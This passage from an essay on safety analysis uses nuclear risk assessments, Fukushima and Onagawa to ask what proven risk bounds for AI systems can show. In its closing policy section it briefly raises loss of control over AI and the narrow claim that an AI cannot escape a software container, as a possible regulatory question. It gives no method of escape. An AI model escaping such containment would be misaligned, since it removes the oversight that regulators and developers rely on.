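This gives only limited support for proof, because Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can show whether formal verification or redundancy works better at such low failure rates. Anyone who prefers proof therefore has to rely on extrapolation or on reasoning about how errors arise.

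### Predicted and actual nuclear accidents

Nuclear engineers have calculated very small risks for decades and also have a record of actual accidents to compare them with. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, they list the events that could start an accident and the ways each protection could fail, then combine the probabilities. One result is the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per year that seriously damage a reactor's core. The reported frequencies for Japanese reactors restarted since the Fukushima accident are mostly between one and ten per million reactor-years.

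*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three core damage events, or five if the three Fukushima meltdowns are counted separately, in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. That is 200 to 500 per million reactor-years.

Even three accidents can be enough to cast doubt on a claimed accident rate. If the worldwide average were one per 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about one in 2,000. If it were one per 10,000, the chance would be about one in five. The record is therefore strong evidence against the first rate, but it fits the second well. It is weaker evidence about any particular modern reactor, because the industry has changed its designs and procedures after each major accident.

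*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that almost all studies of the historical record find that nuclear risk assessments greatly underestimate the danger. The paper also reports the specialists' reply that the method is sound but most assessments have a limited scope. Many cover only normal operation, for example, or only accidents that begin inside the plant. This is a fair defence of the method, but it means that the resulting number is only the probability of a meltdown from the causes considered.

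Fukushima is the clearest case. The US National Academies reported in 2014 that the risk assessments for Japanese plants had covered only internal events, so tsunamis contributed nothing to the calculated risk. Engineers dealt with tsunamis separately, by choosing a maximum height for the plant to withstand. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) traces how this height changed. The first application used 3.122 metres, the height of a tsunami in 1960, though nobody could know the danger that precisely. After 2002, the operator, TEPCO, raised it to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 was about 13 metres high. Four of the six reactors stood on ground only 10 metres above the reference sea level, and the water disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency generators.

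The assumption was explicit, and people had reasons to doubt it. In 2008, TEPCO's own trial calculations produced higher waves, which Synolakis and Kânoğlu put at 8.4 to 10.2 metres. In its 2015 report, the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, described the results of one trial as similar to the flood levels that later occurred. TEPCO was still evaluating the results in 2011 and had taken no further precautions. The IAEA adds that Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima credible, although earthquakes at least that large had occurred in similar geological settings elsewhere.

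The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and met waves about as high as those at Fukushima, but it shut down safely. In 1968, its operator's engineers had estimated from recent tsunamis that the likely maximum was about 3 metres. They also considered the great tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights they did not know, and built the plant at a height of 14.8 metres. Both operators had poor data, but Onagawa's left a much larger margin for what it did not know.

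The tsunami also broke the assumption that safety systems fail independently. The earthquake cut the power lines to Fukushima, and the water then disabled equipment at three levels of defence meant to back one another up. As a simplified example, suppose a dangerous flood comes once in 1,000 years and each of two generators fails to start one time in 100. If these events are independent, the plant loses power during a flood once in ten million years. If the flood disables both generators, the plant loses power once in 1,000 years. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2021) argues that the standard calculation cannot represent such links between the event that starts an accident and the protections against it, and therefore gives too low a result.

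### What the number is still good for

Designers can use a bound to compare designs if they use the same model for all of them. Suppose two designs have proved risks of one in a billion and one in a million, and model error adds one in 100,000 to each. The first is still safer, but its total risk is only about 9% lower, not a thousand times lower. The ranking can also be wrong if the model leaves out something that affects the designs differently. For example, an assessment that covers only internal events leaves out the tsunami protection gained by building a nuclear plant 14.8 metres above sea level instead of 10.

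A target for the risk of disaster limits the acceptable chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a regulator will accept a risk of one in a million, and a wrong model would lead to disaster 1% of the time. The chance that the model is wrong must then be no more than about one in 10,000. A proved bound of one in a billion accounts for only a thousandth of the accepted risk, so the developers should work on checking the model rather than improving the bound. They could also add a monitor that catches nine in ten of the failures caused by a wrong model, which would raise the acceptable chance of a wrong model to about one in 1,000.

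Additional arguments can also reduce the doubt. Physicists at CERN had three reasons to dismiss the danger from black holes. Any black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that did visible damage. If both expectations were wrong, the observed lifetimes of dense stars would still rule out a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly. Two arguments that each have a 1% chance of a flaw have a one in 10,000 chance of both failing, but only if their flaws are independent. They may not be, since Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separate teams can make the same mistakes.

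The number can also be useful because it gives critics something to challenge. Tegmark and Bostrom could correct the RHIC safety case because it set out its reasoning. At Fukushima, the figure of 5.7 metres was specific enough for TEPCO's engineers to compare with a new estimate, but the comparison changed nothing because nobody made TEPCO act on it. A bound can serve this purpose even if it is inaccurate, but critics must be able to see the model, and somebody must have the power to stop the project if the critics are right.

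The most ambitious reading treats the bound, after an adjustment for doubt about the model, as the actual probability of harm. The best argument for this reading is that decisions require such a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risk of catastrophe from AI to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers who warned against launching also had no large statistical trials to draw on. When doing nothing also carries risks, people have to use rough and contested probabilities. Approving or blocking a system implies some view of how dangerous it is, even if nobody states a probability.

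The result may depend almost entirely on guesses. Suppose one expert thinks the model has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong and would then lead to disaster 0.1% of the time. Another thinks it has a 1% chance of being wrong and would then certainly lead to disaster. The first expert puts the probability of disaster at about one in ten million, and the second puts it at one in 100. The proved bound of one in a billion has almost no effect on either estimate. If nobody can justify choosing between them, a range like this, or the corresponding credal set, describes what people know more accurately than any single number.

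A modest proven bound can more reasonably be read as a probability, because testers can check it against experience. If they see about 4,600 representative trials without a failure, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Nobody can check a bound of one in a billion this way. Such a figure is best read as evidence that the dangers in the model are under control and that the remaining risk comes from outside it.

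### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

No calculation can settle how much risk people should accept. Ord and colleagues illustrate this with the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the research, then a disaster that kills all 6.5 billion people then alive must have a probability below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Physicists can help estimate those probabilities, but they have no special authority on whether 1,000 expected deaths is the right limit, or on how much the loss of all future generations should count.

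Dalrymple and colleagues would leave the corresponding decision about AI to collective deliberation. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how developers and governments approach it in practice. Existing regulations and company commitments require developers to assess risks and to act when a risk crosses a threshold. Developers often define these thresholds by what a model can do in tests. If a model can substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks, for instance, its developer may treat the risk as unacceptable. The developer then doesn't have to calculate how many attacks would follow, but the threshold is not a limit on the probability of harm.

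Governments would need methods that are still under development in order to regulate AI by probability. The *Singapore Consensus* notes that AI developers do not yet use probabilistic risk assessment widely, and calls quantitative methods designed for AI an important open area of research. It also reports that experts disagree greatly about how likely people are to lose control of AI within the next several years. Its contributors included staff of AI companies and government bodies, but they took part as individuals, so it is not any government's official position.

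Regulators of other technologies use numerical bounds, though seldom alone. British safety policy requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring reliability helps to demonstrate this but is unlikely to be practical for every system. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and developers who only follow the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. US nuclear regulators require a core damage frequency before they license a reactor. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call probabilistic risk assessment an important tool for supporting decisions, which is a weaker claim than saying its results are accurate probabilities.

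Bishop and colleagues found that standards generally did not specify how much confidence a regulator should demand in such a number. After Sizewell B, a British study group discussed adding a second principle, that developers should be as confident as reasonably practicable that they had met the required level. As of 2011, nobody had adopted it in that form, but Britain's nuclear regulator had begun to ask for independent "confidence-building", in which a team unconnected with the suppliers examines the finished software and how the suppliers produced it.

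AI regulators could likewise ask for a bound and a justified level of doubt about it. They could probably ask this fairly soon for a narrow claim, such as that an AI cannot escape a particular software container, because both the model and the tests are manageable. For a claim about everything an AI might do to society, the doubt would be so large that the bound would hardly affect their decision.

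They would also need to examine the model themselves, because a developer seeking approval has a reason to prefer assumptions that produce a low number. Synolakis and Kânoğlu report that a senior official of Japan's nuclear regulator confirmed the agency had neither commissioned nor reviewed any numerical studies of how high a tsunami could reach at Fukushima. On 7 March 2011, four days before the wave arrived, TEPCO told the agency about its 2009 estimate of 6.1 metres.
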